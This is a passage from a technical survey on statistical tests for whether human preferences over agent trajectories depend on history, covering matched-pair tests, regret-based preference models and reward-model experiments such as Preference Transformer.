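The sum is also 1 on average for a pool of labelers with different Markov rewards and different links, because it is 1 for each labeler, provided the same mix of people answers both queries. Suppose half the pool picks the trajectory that ends in *b* 90% of the time and the other half picks it 10% of the time. If the first half answers only the first query and the second half only the second, both probabilities are 0.9 and the sum is 1.8, even though every labeler's reward is Markov.

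A coin flip before each question prevents this. The coin decides which of the two queries the labeler sees. Let *p* be the probability, at that moment, that the labeler prefers to end with *b*. The labeler then picks the changing trajectory with probability

½p + ½(1 − p) = ½.

Even if *p* differs between questions or depends on earlier answers, the number of picks for a changing trajectory has the same distribution as the number of heads from a fair coin. In 40 flips, a fair coin gives at least 27 heads or at most 13 only 3.8% of the time, so a count in either range over 40 questions rejects every Markov reward at the 5% level. The labeler who likes change picks a changing trajectory at least 27 times about 84% of the time.

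More generally, let *p* be the probability of picking the changing trajectory in either query. For a test at the 5% level that detects the preference 80% of the time, the total number of labels is about

N = ( 1.96 · ½ + 0.84 · √(p(1 − p)) )² / (p − ½)².

| Utility gap in each query | Choice probability | Labels per query |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 20 |
| 0.5 | 62% | 65 |
| 0.25 | 56% | 250 |
| 0.1 | 52.5% | 1,600 |

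The formula gives 17 for the first row, but the cutoff must be a whole number, which raises this to about 20. Halving the gap roughly quadruples the number of labels needed. At four seconds per answer, collecting the labels in the last row takes about three and a half hours for both queries together.

The same test works for longer matched sets, with beginnings *h* and *h′* and endings *w* and *v*. It loses power when one ending is much better than the other. Suppose *w* is better than *v* by 5 after *h* and by 3 after *h′*. The interaction contrast is 2, the same as for the labeler who likes change, but *w* wins 99.3% of comparisons after *h* and 95.3% after *h′*. Detecting that difference takes about 250 labels per query.

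To claim that the reward is Markov, the designer has to choose a tolerance and show that any deviation is smaller. A test that fails to reject does not show this. If the sum is exactly 1 and both choices are 50/50, the designer needs about 430 labels per query for an 80% chance of showing that the sum lies between 0.9 and 1.1. Murjani and Patel also need a tolerance when they work from estimated probabilities, because two estimates of the same distribution almost never agree exactly.

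### Tests for larger designs

With many queries, the usual method is a likelihood-ratio test. The designer fits a Markov reward, then a larger model that contains it, and doubles the gain in log-likelihood to get the test statistic. If the reward is Markov and there are enough labels, this statistic follows a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom for each extra parameter that the data can determine. In the two-step example, the only extra parameter is the interaction contrast. If each changing trajectory wins 15 of its 20 comparisons, the statistic is 10.5, above the 5% cutoff of 3.84.

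The test becomes less powerful as the model gets larger. With ten steps and four actions, letting every pair of steps interact adds 405 parameters. If only one interaction is real, testing all of them together takes about ten times as many labels as testing that one. For the bonus in the earlier example, the joint test takes about 13,000 random labels.

The chi-squared distribution does not apply when the larger model is a reward machine, because if both memory states give the same rewards, the update rule has no effect on any answer and the data cannot determine it. The designer can instead simulate many sets of labels from the fitted Markov reward, refit both models to each set, and see how large a gain in fit arises by chance. An alternative to testing is penalised model choice, which scores each model on its fit minus a penalty for its size.

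Another approach assumes no link. *Conjoint analysis* is a survey method in which people choose between two profiles with random features, such as two job candidates. *Using Machine Learning to Test Causal Hypotheses in Conjoint Analysis* (2022) tests whether a feature affects people's choices in any way, given the other features. The test redraws that feature at random many times and checks whether its apparent influence is larger in the real data than in the redrawn data. The p-values are exact at any sample size.

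For trajectories, the shared beginning can serve as the feature. Suppose the designer draws it at random from several beginnings that end in the same state. A Markov labeler's choice between two endings doesn't depend on the draw. The designer can then use a recurrent network to look for any pattern that links beginnings to answers, and the false-alarm rate stays at 5% whether or not the network models the labeler well.

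### Distance to the nearest Markov reward

*Hypothesis Testing for Generalized Thurstone Models* (Makur and Singh, 2025) tests whether any utilities fit a set of comparisons under a given link. The test fits the utilities to half the labels for each pair, then uses the other half to estimate the squared distance between the true choice probabilities and the fitted ones.

Squaring the observed gaps directly would count noise as misfit. For an even choice with five labels, noise alone adds 0.05 to the squared gap, about as much as the real misfit of a Markov reward for the labeler who likes change. Makur and Singh correct for this. If the first option wins *Z* of *k* comparisons, they estimate the square of its probability by

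Z(Z − 1) / ( k(k − 1) ),

which is right on average. The correction needs at least two labels per pair in the second half, so it cannot use data in which each pair has a single label. When the data include every pair of *n* items, with *k* labels each, the smallest average misfit that any test can reliably detect is of the order 1/√(nk). In practice, they set the cutoff by simulating data from models that fit.

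This test cannot detect history dependence as it stands. Utilities of 1 for *ab* and *ba* and 0 for *aa* and *bb* perfectly fit the labeler who likes change, so that labeler's comparisons would pass. To test for a Markov reward, the designer has to fit additive utilities instead of free ones. The nearest additive utility predicts an even chance for every query, which is wrong by 0.23 whenever a changing trajectory is compared with a repeating one. Makur and Singh's theorems cover free utilities, so the cutoff for the additive version would have to come from simulation.

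### Random rankings

Michel Regenwetter and colleagues in mathematical psychology test preferences without a link function. In their models, a person draws a ranking at random for each choice and answers according to it, so the choice probabilities are weighted averages of the answers that the individual rankings give. All such averages form a polytope, a many-dimensional solid with flat faces, and the researchers test whether the observed frequencies could have come from a point inside it. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) applies the same criterion to language models.

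A Markov version allows only the rankings that additive utilities produce, which are eight of the 24 in the two-step example. Each of the eight puts either *ab* above *aa* or *ba* above *bb*, but not both, so every mixture of them satisfies the matched-pair equation. With all 24 rankings, the sum in that equation can be anything from 0 to 2, and the ordinary test would again miss the preference for change.

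Sampling noise complicates these tests because observed frequencies can fall outside the polytope even when the true probabilities lie inside it. The analysis therefore needs order-constrained statistics, which take the inequalities into account. *Extended Formulations for Order Polytopes through Network Flows* (2017) notes that researchers know the full list of inequalities only for small numbers of options. For this reason, Regenwetter and Davis-Stober used four options in one set of tests and five in another.

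*Nonparametric Analysis of Random Utility Models* (2016) develops a test for when one can list the corners of the polytope but not its faces. The test would suit Markov rewards, for which the corners are the additive rankings. But with two actions, the number of these rankings grows from 96 for three steps to 5,376 for four and almost two million for five, so listing them all soon becomes impractical.

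### Tests of the Markov property in decision data

A separate line of work tests whether an environment is Markov. *Does the Markov Decision Process Fit the Data* (Shi, Wan and colleagues, 2020) tests whether the next state depends on anything before the current state and action. One model predicts the next state from the current state and action, and another predicts the previous state and action from them. If the environment is Markov, the errors of the two models are unrelated, so their product averages zero. The product still averages zero if only one of the two models is correct.

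Shi and colleagues applied the test to hourly records of six people with type 1 diabetes over eight weeks. They lengthened the state one hour at a time until the test stopped rejecting. The p-values for one to four hours were 0, 0, 0.001 and 0.068, so they chose four hours of history at the 1% level. Of the ten lengths they tried, four hours also gave the treatment policy with the highest estimated value.

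These tests need a next state or a reward at every step, but a preference dataset has only one answer per comparison of two whole trajectories. The product of errors has a counterpart for comparisons. Under an additive utility, the answer depends only on the state-action pairs that don't cancel between the two trajectories. The designer can use those pairs to predict both the answer and some feature of the history, then check whether the two prediction errors are related. This adaptation is an inference from Shi and colleagues' method, and their theorems don't cover it.

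The original test is also useful before any labeling, because it can show that the recorded state leaves something out. If opening the door led to a new room, the next location would depend on whether the person had the key, and the test could detect this. In the version where the person always returns to the hall, the current location alone predicts the next one, so the environment passes the test even though the reward still depends on the key.

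### False alarms

A wrong link function can make a Markov reward look history-dependent. Suppose *a* is worth 2 more than *b* at each step and labelers answer at random 10% of the time. If they compare *ab*, *ba* and *aa* only with *bb*, the log-odds of preferring each to *bb* are 1.68, 1.68 and 2.65. Treating these log-odds as utility differences, as a Bradley–Terry model without random errors does, gives an interaction contrast of 0.71, although the true value is zero. Collecting more labels makes the estimate more precise but does not correct this error. The matched-pair test remains valid because its two queries involve the same utility difference with the sign reversed.

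Pooling labelers with different preferences has a similar effect. If half the labelers value *a* above *b* by 3 at each step and the other half are indifferent, the same three queries give a false contrast of 0.86. The matched-pair test remains valid under pooling if the same mix of people answers both queries.

Some labelers favour the clip on the left or the right. If the changing trajectory is always on the left, an indifferent labeler whose log-odds shift by 0.5 towards the left picks it 62% of the time in both queries. With 65 labels per query, this labeler fails the test about 80% of the time. Randomising the sides removes the problem, because the bias then favours each trajectory equally often. *Minimax Hypothesis Testing for the Bradley-Terry-Luce Model* (Makur and Singh, 2024) splits the distance from a Bradley–Terry model into one part for order effects, such as this bias or home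 advantage in sports, and another for choice probabilities that no set of scores can produce.

Labelers' preferences can also change over time. Someone who prefers to end with *b* in the morning and with *a* in the afternoon will seem to prefer trajectories that change if the first query comes only in the morning and the second only in the afternoon. The coin flip protects against this because it gives a changing trajectory an even chance of being preferred at every question.

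The matched-pair test can fail when noise depends on how a trajectory begins. Suppose a labeler always values *b* more than *a* at the second step, but watches less carefully when the first step is *b*. The labeler might pick *ab* over *aa* 73% of the time but *bb* over *ba* only 60% of the time. Then *ba* wins 40% of its comparisons, and the win rates of the two changing trajectories, *ab* and *ba*, sum to 1.13 instead of 1. A weaker test allows for this by assuming only that the better trajectory wins more than half the time. *Is Complexity the Problem?* (2026) describes how to test this and other assumptions weaker than Bradley–Terry. For two queries, the designer can follow the sign test in *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise* (2026), which checks whether two probabilities lie significantly on opposite sides of one half. The designer would reject a Markov reward only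 if both changing trajectories win significantly more than half their comparisons, or both win significantly less.

With a preference of 73%, this takes about 40 labels per query instead of 20. It also misses any history dependence that weakens a preference without reversing it. It can still fail when the labels come from a pool of people. Suppose half the labelers prefer to end with *b*, and choose that ending 90% of the time after *a* but 60% after *b*. The others prefer to end with *a*, and choose that ending 60% of the time after *a* but 90% after *b*. Each trajectory that changes from one to the other then wins 65% of the time, although no labeler's preference reverses.

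If the recorded state leaves out something the labeler can see, the matched-pair test rejects the hypothesis that a Markov reward fits. This is correct for that state, but it doesn't show that the labeler's judgement depends on the past. The labeler may be responding to something visible in the current clip, such as the key in the person's hand. The designer can add the suspected variable to the state and repeat the test with beginnings that match on it.

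Labelers may also look ahead. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (2024) models people who judge a clip by the sum of its rewards plus a value for its final state. The matched-pair test remains valid under this model if each ending leads to the same final state after both beginnings, because the added values are then the same in both queries. Another rival explanation is that labelers judge decisions by regret.

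Running many tests produces false alarms even when each test is sound. The ten-step example has 405 matched sets for pairs of steps, and if each is tested at the 5% level, about 20 tests would reject a Markov reward by chance. Dividing the 5% by 405 keeps the chance of any false alarm below 5%. Detecting a preference of 73% then takes about 50 labels per query, or 40,500 for all the sets, which is 45 hours of labeling. It takes less labeling to search one batch of labels for suspicious sets and then test only those sets on new labels.

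Checking the results repeatedly and stopping at the first rejection has a similar effect. Five evenly spaced checks at the 5% level raise the false-alarm rate to about 14%. To prevent this, the designer can fix the number of labels in advance or use a stricter cutoff at each check. Makur and Singh's 2025 paper includes error bounds that hold at every sample size at once, so they allow repeated checks.

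### Evidence from human labels

No published study appears to have run the matched-pair test, or any other test against all Markov rewards, on human comparisons of trajectories. One may exist, though, because the relevant work is spread over several fields.

*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* comes closest to showing this. Workers recruited online compared short routes on a grid where a delivery vehicle earned 50 points for reaching its destination, lost 50 for hitting a sheep, and lost 1 or 2 per cell depending on the road surface. When two routes had the same difference in points, people's choices still varied with how good the starting and final positions were. This is evidence against the assumption that people simply add up the designer's points. It does not rule out every Markov reward, because one with potential shaping can produce the same pattern if the potential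 is the value of a position.

Makur and Singh's 2025 paper applied its test to human votes between chatbots on the LMSYS leaderboard. Across repeated random splits of the data, the test statistic exceeded the cutoff for Bradley–Terry about 10% of the time for small groups of models and about 60% of the time for the 21 models that appeared most often. The items compared were chatbots rather than individual responses, so the misfit does not show whether people's judgement of one part of a response depends on what came before it.

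## Can regret-based judgement pass for history dependence?

In the regret model, people judge a segment by how far its decisions fall short of optimal ones, not by the reward earned along the way, so they consider what could still happen after the segment ends. A designer who assumes that they add up the rewards in the segment will find choices that don't fit, and might attribute them to memory. But if the labeler's reward is Markov, regret is also a sum of Markov terms, so it looks like history dependence only when the fitted model lacks information that the labeler uses.

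### The regret model

Let V*(s) be the highest expected reward that the agent can still earn from state *s*, and let Q*(s, a) be the highest it can earn if it takes action *a* first. The optimal advantage is

A*(s, a) = Q*(s, a) − V*(s).

It is zero for an optimal action and negative for a mistake. For a segment τ that starts in state s₀ and ends in state s_L, *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* defines regret in a deterministic environment as

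regret(τ) = V*(s₀) − ( Σₜ rₜ + V*(s_L) ).

This is the value available at the start, minus what the agent earned and what it can still earn afterwards. In a random environment a good decision can turn out badly, so the general definition counts only the decisions:

regret(τ) = Σₜ [ V*(sₜ) − Q*(sₜ, aₜ) ] = −Σₜ A*(sₜ, aₜ).

The two formulas agree when transitions are deterministic. The labeler then chooses τ over τ′ with probability

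P(τ ≻ τ′) = σ( regret(τ′) − regret(τ) ).

Suppose a robot is ten steps from a goal and every step costs 1. In one clip it takes two steps towards the goal, and in another it takes two steps away from it.

| Segment | Partial return | Value of the last state | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two steps towards the goal | −2 | −8 | 0 |
| Two steps away | −2 | −12 | 4 |

A labeler who adds up rewards picks either clip half the time. A regret labeler picks the first 98% of the time.

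The formulas differ when luck is involved. A lottery ticket that costs 1 and pays 100 with probability 0.5% loses 0.5 on average. Under the general formula, buying it has a regret of 0.5 whether or not it wins. Under the deterministic formula, buying it has a regret of 1 if it loses and −99 if it wins. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* treats judging by the deterministic formula as a separate model, called change in expected return.

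For full trajectories in a deterministic environment with a fixed start, regret is a constant minus the return, so labelers who judge by regret give the same answers as those who judge by return. The choice between the two models matters when labelers compare segments or when the environment is random.

### What regret labels identify

*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* proves that regret labels identify the optimal policies. Suppose the data contain every pair of segments of some fixed length, infinitely often, and the labeler chooses the segment with less regret more than half the time. Then any reward that fits the data perfectly under the regret model has the same optimal policies as the labeler's reward. The top-ranked segments are those with zero regret, and they contain exactly the optimal actions, so two rewards that produce the same ranking agree on which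 actions are optimal.

Labels based on partial return don't always have this property. Suppose an agent can take a safe action worth 0 or a gamble that loses 10 half the time and wins a prize otherwise. The prize is 11 under one reward function and 9 under another. A noiseless labeler who judges returns ranks winning above safety and safety above losing in both cases, although gambling is optimal only when the prize is 11. A regret labeler gives the gamble the same rating whether it wins or loses, and prefers it to the safe action only when gambling is optimal.

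Another counterexample needs no randomness. Suppose one route to an exit takes a single step with reward −4, and another takes two steps with equal rewards. The longer route is better if those rewards are −1 each, and the shorter route is better if they are −3 each. In both cases, noiseless comparisons of single steps rank each step of the longer route above the −4 step, so they can't determine which route is better.

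Even with noise, the free constant is still a problem in tasks that can end early. With one-step segments, partial return also gives no information about the discount factor, whereas regret depends on it.

However, the theorem identifies policies in one environment and not the reward itself. Take any function V that is zero once the episode is over, and let

r(s, a) = A*(s, a) + V(s) − E[ V(s′) ].

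Each choice of V gives a reward whose optimal value function is V and whose advantage is A*. All of these rewards predict the same regret labels, noisy or not. In the robot example, a reward of −1 per step gives the same regret as a reward of 0 for each step towards the goal and −2 for each step away.

### The delivery study

The human evidence comes mainly from the delivery grid, where people's choices varied with the value of the start and end positions. The researchers recruited 143 people online, taught them the rewards as sums of money, and let them practise driving the vehicle. They removed 58 people who scored poorly on a comprehension test and 35 who had preferred hitting a sheep to avoiding one. The remaining 50 people gave 1,812 labels on pairs of three-step segments.

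| Model | Cross-entropy loss | Typical probability of the actual answer |
|---|---|---|
| Even chance for every pair | 0.69 | 50% |
| Partial return | 0.62 | 54% |
| Regret | 0.57 | 57% |

The last column is the geometric mean, e^(−loss). Regret fits better, but both models leave most of the variation in people's answers unexplained. How much better regret fits also depends on the choice of pairs, and the researchers deliberately included many on which the two models disagree.

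The researchers also used the labels to learn rewards. With training sets of about 18 to 91 labels, the regret model led to a near-optimal policy more often than the partial return model did. With 181 or more labels, both models always led to one. This second result is partly due to an extra batch of labels that the researchers collected to help the partial return model. Without that batch, the partial return model had done worse than a random policy.

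Removing people who misunderstood the task probably favours the regret model, since judging regret requires knowing what good driving looks like. Considering future outcomes is not evidence of history dependence, since both models assume a Markov reward.

### Why regret passes the matched-pair test

The general formula for regret is already a sum over steps. If the reward is Markov, the best continuation from a state doesn't depend on how the agent got there, so V*, Q* and A* don't either. In an episode of fixed length they may depend on the time step *t*, which gives

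−regret(τ) = Σₜ A*(t, sₜ, aₜ).

This is an additive utility with A* as its stage-dependent Markov reward. A Markov model that takes the time step, state and action as input can therefore fit regret labels exactly. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) makes the same observation about the fitting procedure. Both preference models sum a function *g* over the steps and minimise the same loss, and only the interpretation of *g* differs.

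It follows that regret can't cause a rejection in the matched-pair test, which compares the same two endings, *w* and *v*, after different beginnings. For any beginning *h* of a given length that ends in a given state,

regret(hv) − regret(hw) = regret(v) − regret(w),

because the regret of *h* cancels. In the two-step example, the win rates of *ab* over *aa* and of *ba* over *bb* still sum to 1. A regret labeler with a Markov reward cannot have a preference for change, since choosing *b* at the second step is an equally large mistake after *a* and after *b*.

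Judging by outcomes leads to almost the same conclusion. The deterministic regret formula is a sum of terms V*(sₜ) − rₜ − V*(sₜ₊₁), so it is additive as long as the model also takes the next state as an input.

If the labeler's reward depends on a memory state *m*, the advantage generally does too, becoming A*(m, s, a). The matched-pair test can detect this dependence in regret labels just as it can in labels based on return.

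### When regret looks like memory

These derivations assume that the model has every input the labeler uses. When an input is missing, a model with memory may fit better because it can reconstruct that input from the past. The four cases below, and the queries that separate them from true history dependence, are inferred from the formulas, not taken from published experiments.

**The reward model's input omits the next state.** A robot on ice tries to step from one cell to the next, and half the time it slips and stays where it is. A labeler who judges decisions ignores the slips, but one who judges outcomes counts them against the robot. A stationary model given only the current state and action can't identify a slip, because that requires knowing the previous cell. If the robot is in cell 2, its step succeeded if it came from cell 1 and failed if it was already in cell 2. An experiment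 can separate this effect from history dependence by using two beginnings of equal length that end in cell 2, one with a slip and one with a successful step, and following each with the same two endings. Each comparison is between endings that follow the same beginning, so the effect of the slip cancels. If the preference between endings still changes with the beginning, the past matters in some other way.

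**The clock is missing.** Suppose a robot is three steps from a goal worth 10, each step costs 1, and waiting is free. With four steps left, waiting has no regret. With three left, waiting has a regret of 7, because the robot can no longer arrive in time. With two left, the goal is already out of reach, so waiting has no regret and walking has a regret of 1. A stationary model must give waiting the same score in all three cases, while a recurrent network can count the steps. A useful query shows the same pair of clips twice, with different times on a visible clock. If the judgement is based on regret, the answer should change with the clock, but not with the earlier part of the trajectory if the clock stays the same.

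Discounting causes a similar problem. If labelers discount each later step in a clip by a factor of 0.9, a mistake at the tenth step counts 39% as much as the same mistake at the first. A network that tracks its position in the clip can capture this, unlike a stationary model without the discount. Matched beginnings have equal lengths, so the discount shrinks the difference between the endings by the same factor in both queries. If the lengths differed, it would look as if the beginning had changed the preference.

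**Part of the state is missing.** In the key-and-door example, a location-only state hides the key, and the matched-pair test rejects both when labelers judge by return and when they judge by regret. With regret judgements, we can learn that the key matters even from clips too short to show the door opening. Suppose a person is in the hall with two steps left, and each clip shows only the next step, either going to the door or waiting. Neither step earns a reward, so a labeler who judges by return is indifferent. A labeler who judges by regret and knows about the key picks going to the door 73% of the time if the person has the key, because waiting would forfeit the reward of 1, and 50% of the time if not.

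To isolate the effect of having the key, the designer can use two beginnings in which the person picks it up at different times. If the preference for trying the door still differs between them, something else in the past matters.

**The labeler's idea of optimal play changes.** A labeler may not know whether a floor is icy until the beginning of a clip shows the robot slipping. Running then looks like a mistake, though it would have looked sensible if the robot hadn't slipped. The labeler's preference between running and walking therefore depends on the past even though their reward is Markov. To test for this, the designer can tell labelers that the floor is icy and repeat the matched pair. If the effect disappears, it came from their beliefs about the environment. Labelers may also get better at recognising good play during a session, which the designer can check by repeating some queries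 at the end.

### Using an advantage as a reward

A designer who assumes partial return but collects regret labels will fit an advantage function and treat it as a reward. Knox and colleagues show that this would be harmless if the fit were perfect. The best action in every state would earn 0 and every other action would earn less, so the optimal policies would be the same as under the true reward, whatever the discount factor. The agent could also learn faster, because the reward at each step would immediately show whether the action was a mistake.

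A fitted advantage is not exact, and comparisons of equally long segments do not determine its additive constant. In the earlier example, a robot receives a reward of −1 per step until it reaches a goal. The true advantage is 0 for a step towards the goal and −2 for a step away. Adding 1.5 to both does not change any comparison of equally long segments, but the robot now receives −0.5 for a step away from the goal and 1.5 for a step towards it. It gains 1 from every round trip, so if the episode has no time limit, it can move back and forth forever. An error in the other direction gives every loop a negative total reward, which encourages an agent to end the episode even in a task where it should continue.

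Knox and colleagues tested this explanation with synthetic regret labels in 90 small grid worlds. They compared an agent that maximised the total fitted advantage with one that chose the action with the highest fitted advantage in each state. The two performed differently in 75 of 1,080 runs, and the sign of the best loop's total correctly predicted which did better in 73 of those. Choosing the highest advantage in each state avoids the problem, since adding a constant to every advantage doesn't change which action has the highest one, but it assumes that the labels reflect regret. Another remedy is to include steps after the end of an episode, all worth zero, in the training segments. This moved the best advantage in each state closer to zero, but not exactly to zero.

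The mistake is more serious when the environment changes. Suppose someone installs a lift to the goal in the cell behind the robot. Under the true reward, stepping back now gives a total of −1 and walking forward gives −10. The old advantage is still −2 for stepping back and 0 for each step forward, so the robot walks forward. Regret labels, like demonstrations, describe what is best under particular dynamics.

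Knox and colleagues apply the same reading to language models. Developers often fit a score to single responses and then choose each response to maximise that score alone, even in multi-turn conversations. This ignores the rest of the conversation if the score is a reward, but it is correct if the score is an advantage, because the labelers have already taken the rest into account. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) makes a similar case for regret, arguing that people judge partial text by its likely continuations and by the alternatives the writer didn't take.

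### What labelers would have to know

The main objection to the regret model is that labelers may not know the optimal behaviour. People often want to train an agent because they can't work out the best actions themselves. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* gives an example in which a person wants a robot to reach a treasure quickly and wrongly believes that leaving the grid on the left brings the robot back on the right, so they prefer a clip in which the robot moves left. A learner that uses a correct model of the grid, and assumes that the labeler does too, infers that the left edge must carry a large reward.

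In the paper's own model, labelers add a value V(s_L) for a clip's final state, which is their estimate, right or wrong, of what will follow. The learner fits both *r* and V, so V can represent the mistaken belief about the left edge. The paper proves that, under its assumptions about how people imagine the future, if a pair (*r*, V) reproduces all of a person's preferences between partial trajectories, then *r* ranks full futures as that person does.

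That result depends on comparing clips with different starts. If both clips start in the same state, potential shaping with V as the potential can move the estimate of the future into the reward without changing any answer. A learner trained only on such pairs can't distinguish a person who values the left edge from one who just expects good things to follow from it. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* assumes that both clips start in the same state, so data from its setup would not separate goals from beliefs.

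Assmus and colleagues assume that labelers need less knowledge. Labelers in their model have to understand only how the environment behaves under the policy they are judging, which may involve far fewer situations than optimal play. If labelers judge this way, the learner needs to know which policy produced each clip. *Policy-labeled Preference Learning* (2025) argues that a regret-based learner without this information attributes a poor policy's mistakes to randomness in the environment.

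The regret model also assumes that people judge risks by their expected value. *Risk-Aware Preference Learning for Stochastic Outcomes* (2026) warns that a learner with this assumption may mistake risk aversion for dislike of particular outcomes, although its proposed correction has not yet been tested on people. Some attitudes to risk would be true history dependence, as in Bowling and colleagues' example of an agent penalised for variance.

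Other departures fit neither model. In a robotics study in *Residual Reward Models* (2025), five volunteers could see each clip's return while labeling. For pairs like the one the paper illustrates, most volunteers preferred the clip with the lower return, because a high-scoring movement can look clumsy or indirect. An indirect movement may have high regret, but a dislike of clumsiness could equally be a Markov preference that the designer's reward omits.

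### Training labelers to follow a model

The designer can also try to influence people to choose as a given preference model predicts. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* tested this in grid tasks with known rewards. In one experiment, people saw either each clip's partial return or its regret while they chose. Each group had 39 to 43 people, and both groups' choices moved significantly closer to the model whose numbers they saw. A designer can't show people these numbers in practice, because calculating them requires already having the reward.

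Teaching people to calculate one of the quantities also worked, with ten people per group, but it worked less well when they then labeled a different task. People trained on partial return still followed it more closely than an untrained group did, but people trained on regret followed regret no more closely than the untrained group and reported more trouble concentrating. Even so, the untrained group's labels fitted regret better than the partial-return group's labels fitted partial return, which suggests that people judge something like regret without calculating it.

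Changing only the question had smaller effects. Asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" instead of "Which path do you prefer?" moved answers significantly towards partial return. Asking "Which path reflects better decision-making?" moved them slightly towards regret, but not significantly. In a version with tunnels that lead to random exits, a question meant to move answers towards change in expected return instead made regret fit them significantly better. These experiments had nine or ten people per group. The significance tests compared individual labels, and each person gave many labels, so the p-values may overstate how well the results would hold for other people.

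People trained on the partial return model followed it more closely than untrained people did, but the rewards learned from their labels performed worse. The researchers attribute this to the limits on what partial return can identify.

A test of history dependence must use the same wording in both halves of a matched set. Otherwise, a change in how people judge could look like an effect of the beginning. Comparing answers to different wordings can help explain a positive result. If the beginning affects answers about decision-making but not answers about immediate outcomes, the past probably changes what labelers expect to happen next, as the key does before anyone reaches the door.

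## Do models with memory find something real in human labels?

Experiments on reward models with memory can provide evidence about three separate claims: that the model predicts new labels better, that an agent trained on its reward performs better, and that the labels depend on history. Any of these can be true without the others. Memory can improve prediction because past positions reveal a speed that the recorded state leaves out. An agent can perform better because the model spreads its reward in a way that is easier to learn from. And modeling a real dependence on history may hardly improve prediction. For example, modeling the bonus for *a* at the second step and *b* at the ninth lowered the loss on random pairs by only 0.003 per label.

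For human labels, the main results of the comparisons discussed here are the trained agents' scores, which are only indirect evidence about what the labels depend on.

### Labels from a known rule

Early and colleagues wrote the formulas that scored their episodes, so they knew which labels depended on history. In two of their five tasks, the formula depends only on the position and the time step. In Timer, the treasure zone gives a reward of −1 per step for the first 50 steps and +1 per step afterwards, and in Moving, the zone slides from side to side. A stage-dependent Markov reward could fit both, but the memoryless baseline did not receive the time step as an input. The formula depends on past events in the other three tasks, which are the key-and-treasure task (Key), the adapted moon landing, and Charger, which gives more reward the longer the agent has charged.

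Memory helped the networks predict total reward. On new episodes of the Key task, the mean squared error was 7.76 for the memoryless network and between 0.36 and 0.49 for three recurrent networks. The network with the lowest error on totals was hardly better than the memoryless one at predicting the reward for single steps (an error of 0.010 against 0.011). This fits the earlier result that totals don't determine how reward is divided among steps.

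Early and colleagues also tested a task that required no memory. Each step showed a switch position and a value, and the reward was the value if the switch was on. Two of the recurrent networks predicted totals with errors of 0.008 and 0.062. When the reward instead depended on a hidden dial turned by earlier steps, the memoryless network's error was 5.49. Unneeded memory therefore did little harm, but the networks had 4,000 exact scores for sequences of 10 to 20 steps. With only a few hundred noisy choices between longer clips, a network could much more easily learn false patterns.

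The agents' performance did not reliably indicate how accurate the reward was. In Timer and the moon landing, agents trained with the reward and memory from the best recurrent network outperformed agents that received the true reward and the true hidden state. Early and colleagues suggest that the learned memory was easier to use and that some errors in the reward may have helped.

### Preference Transformer on human labels

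Kim and colleagues compared reward models on human choices. They did the labeling themselves, choosing between three-second clips of 100 steps, with 100 to 1,000 queries per dataset. Agents then learned from existing recordings with the algorithm Implicit Q-Learning (IQL). Each score in the table is an average over four datasets, with eight training runs each. Scores for the robot arm are success rates. For the other tasks, 0 is the score of random behaviour and 100 that of an expert.

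| Task | Markov reward | Recurrent network | Preference Transformer | Benchmark's own reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AntMaze (a four-legged robot in a maze) | 20 | 24 | 49 | 59 |
| Locomotion (Hopper and Walker2d) | 62 | 71 | 84 | 84 |
| Robot arm (lifting a cube, moving a can) | 73 | 69 | 75 | 79 |

Preference Transformer beat the Markov reward by 29, 21 and 2 points. But the recurrent network also has memory, and it gained only 4 points on AntMaze and lost 4 on the robot arm. Preference Transformer differs from the Markov model in its architecture and importance weights as well as its memory, so we can't credit the whole margin to memory.

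Most of the locomotion margin comes from one dataset, the recordings of a partly trained Hopper, a one-legged robot. On that dataset, training with the Markov reward gave a score of 12, and training with Preference Transformer gave 85. On the two datasets for the two-legged Walker2d, the models' scores were within 2 points of each other. The eight runs per dataset repeat the training on the same labels, so they don't show whether the results generalise to other labelers.

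The experiment's scores would also show little benefit from capturing a real dependence on the past. They come from the benchmark's own reward, which is Markov, and the agents saw only the current state, so they couldn't act on the history available to the reward model. When Kim and colleagues gave the agents a little history, in the form of the previous step's predicted reward, Preference Transformer's average fell from 49 to 38 on AntMaze and from 84 to 77 on locomotion. They attribute the drop to IQL's design and settings, both meant for Markov problems. The agents also trained on the step rewards without the importance weights, so they maximised something other than the utility fitted to the labels.

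### Scripted labels as a control

If labels come from a Markov reward, any history dependence a model learns from them is an artefact, and its size measures overfitting. Suppose an indifferent labeler compares *ab* with *aa* and *ba* with *bb*, 50 times each. The true interaction contrast is zero, but a model with memory can fit any value, and its estimate has a standard error of 0.4. With ten answers per query, the standard error is 0.9, almost half the true contrast of the labeler who likes change. For a large network, the designer can compute the same contrast on many matched sets of trajectories, after training on human labels and again after training on Markov labels for the same clips. Only the amount by which the contrast is larger with human labels is evidence of a real dependence.

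Kim and colleagues ran a version of this control that measured agents' scores instead of contrasts. A script labeled each pair by comparing the two clips' total benchmark rewards, and it never made mistakes.

| Task | Preference Transformer's lead, human labels | Its lead, scripted labels |
|---|---|---|
| AntMaze | 29 | 24 |
| Locomotion | 21 | 0.5 |
| Robot arm | 2 | 0.3 |

On AntMaze, most of the model's lead appears even when the labels don't depend on history. Kim and colleagues suggest that the model uses history to produce a better-shaped reward. That is a good reason to use the model, but it isn't evidence of how people judge.

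On locomotion, models with memory lead only with human labels. History-dependent judgements could explain this, but human labels also differ from the script's in other ways. They are noisier, and labelers were instructed to mark down a robot that landed unsteadily or was about to fall, even if it had travelled farther. A Markov reward can penalise a fall if the current state shows it. The same applies to one of the paper's examples of disagreement, in which the script preferred a robot that was closer to the goal but had flipped onto its back.

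A better control would fit a Markov reward to the human labels and use it to generate new labels for the same clips, matching both the criteria and the amount of noise in the human labels. Researchers can also add errors to scripted labels. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026) used two noise levels, which changed 16% and 28% of the labels.

### Stronger Markov baselines

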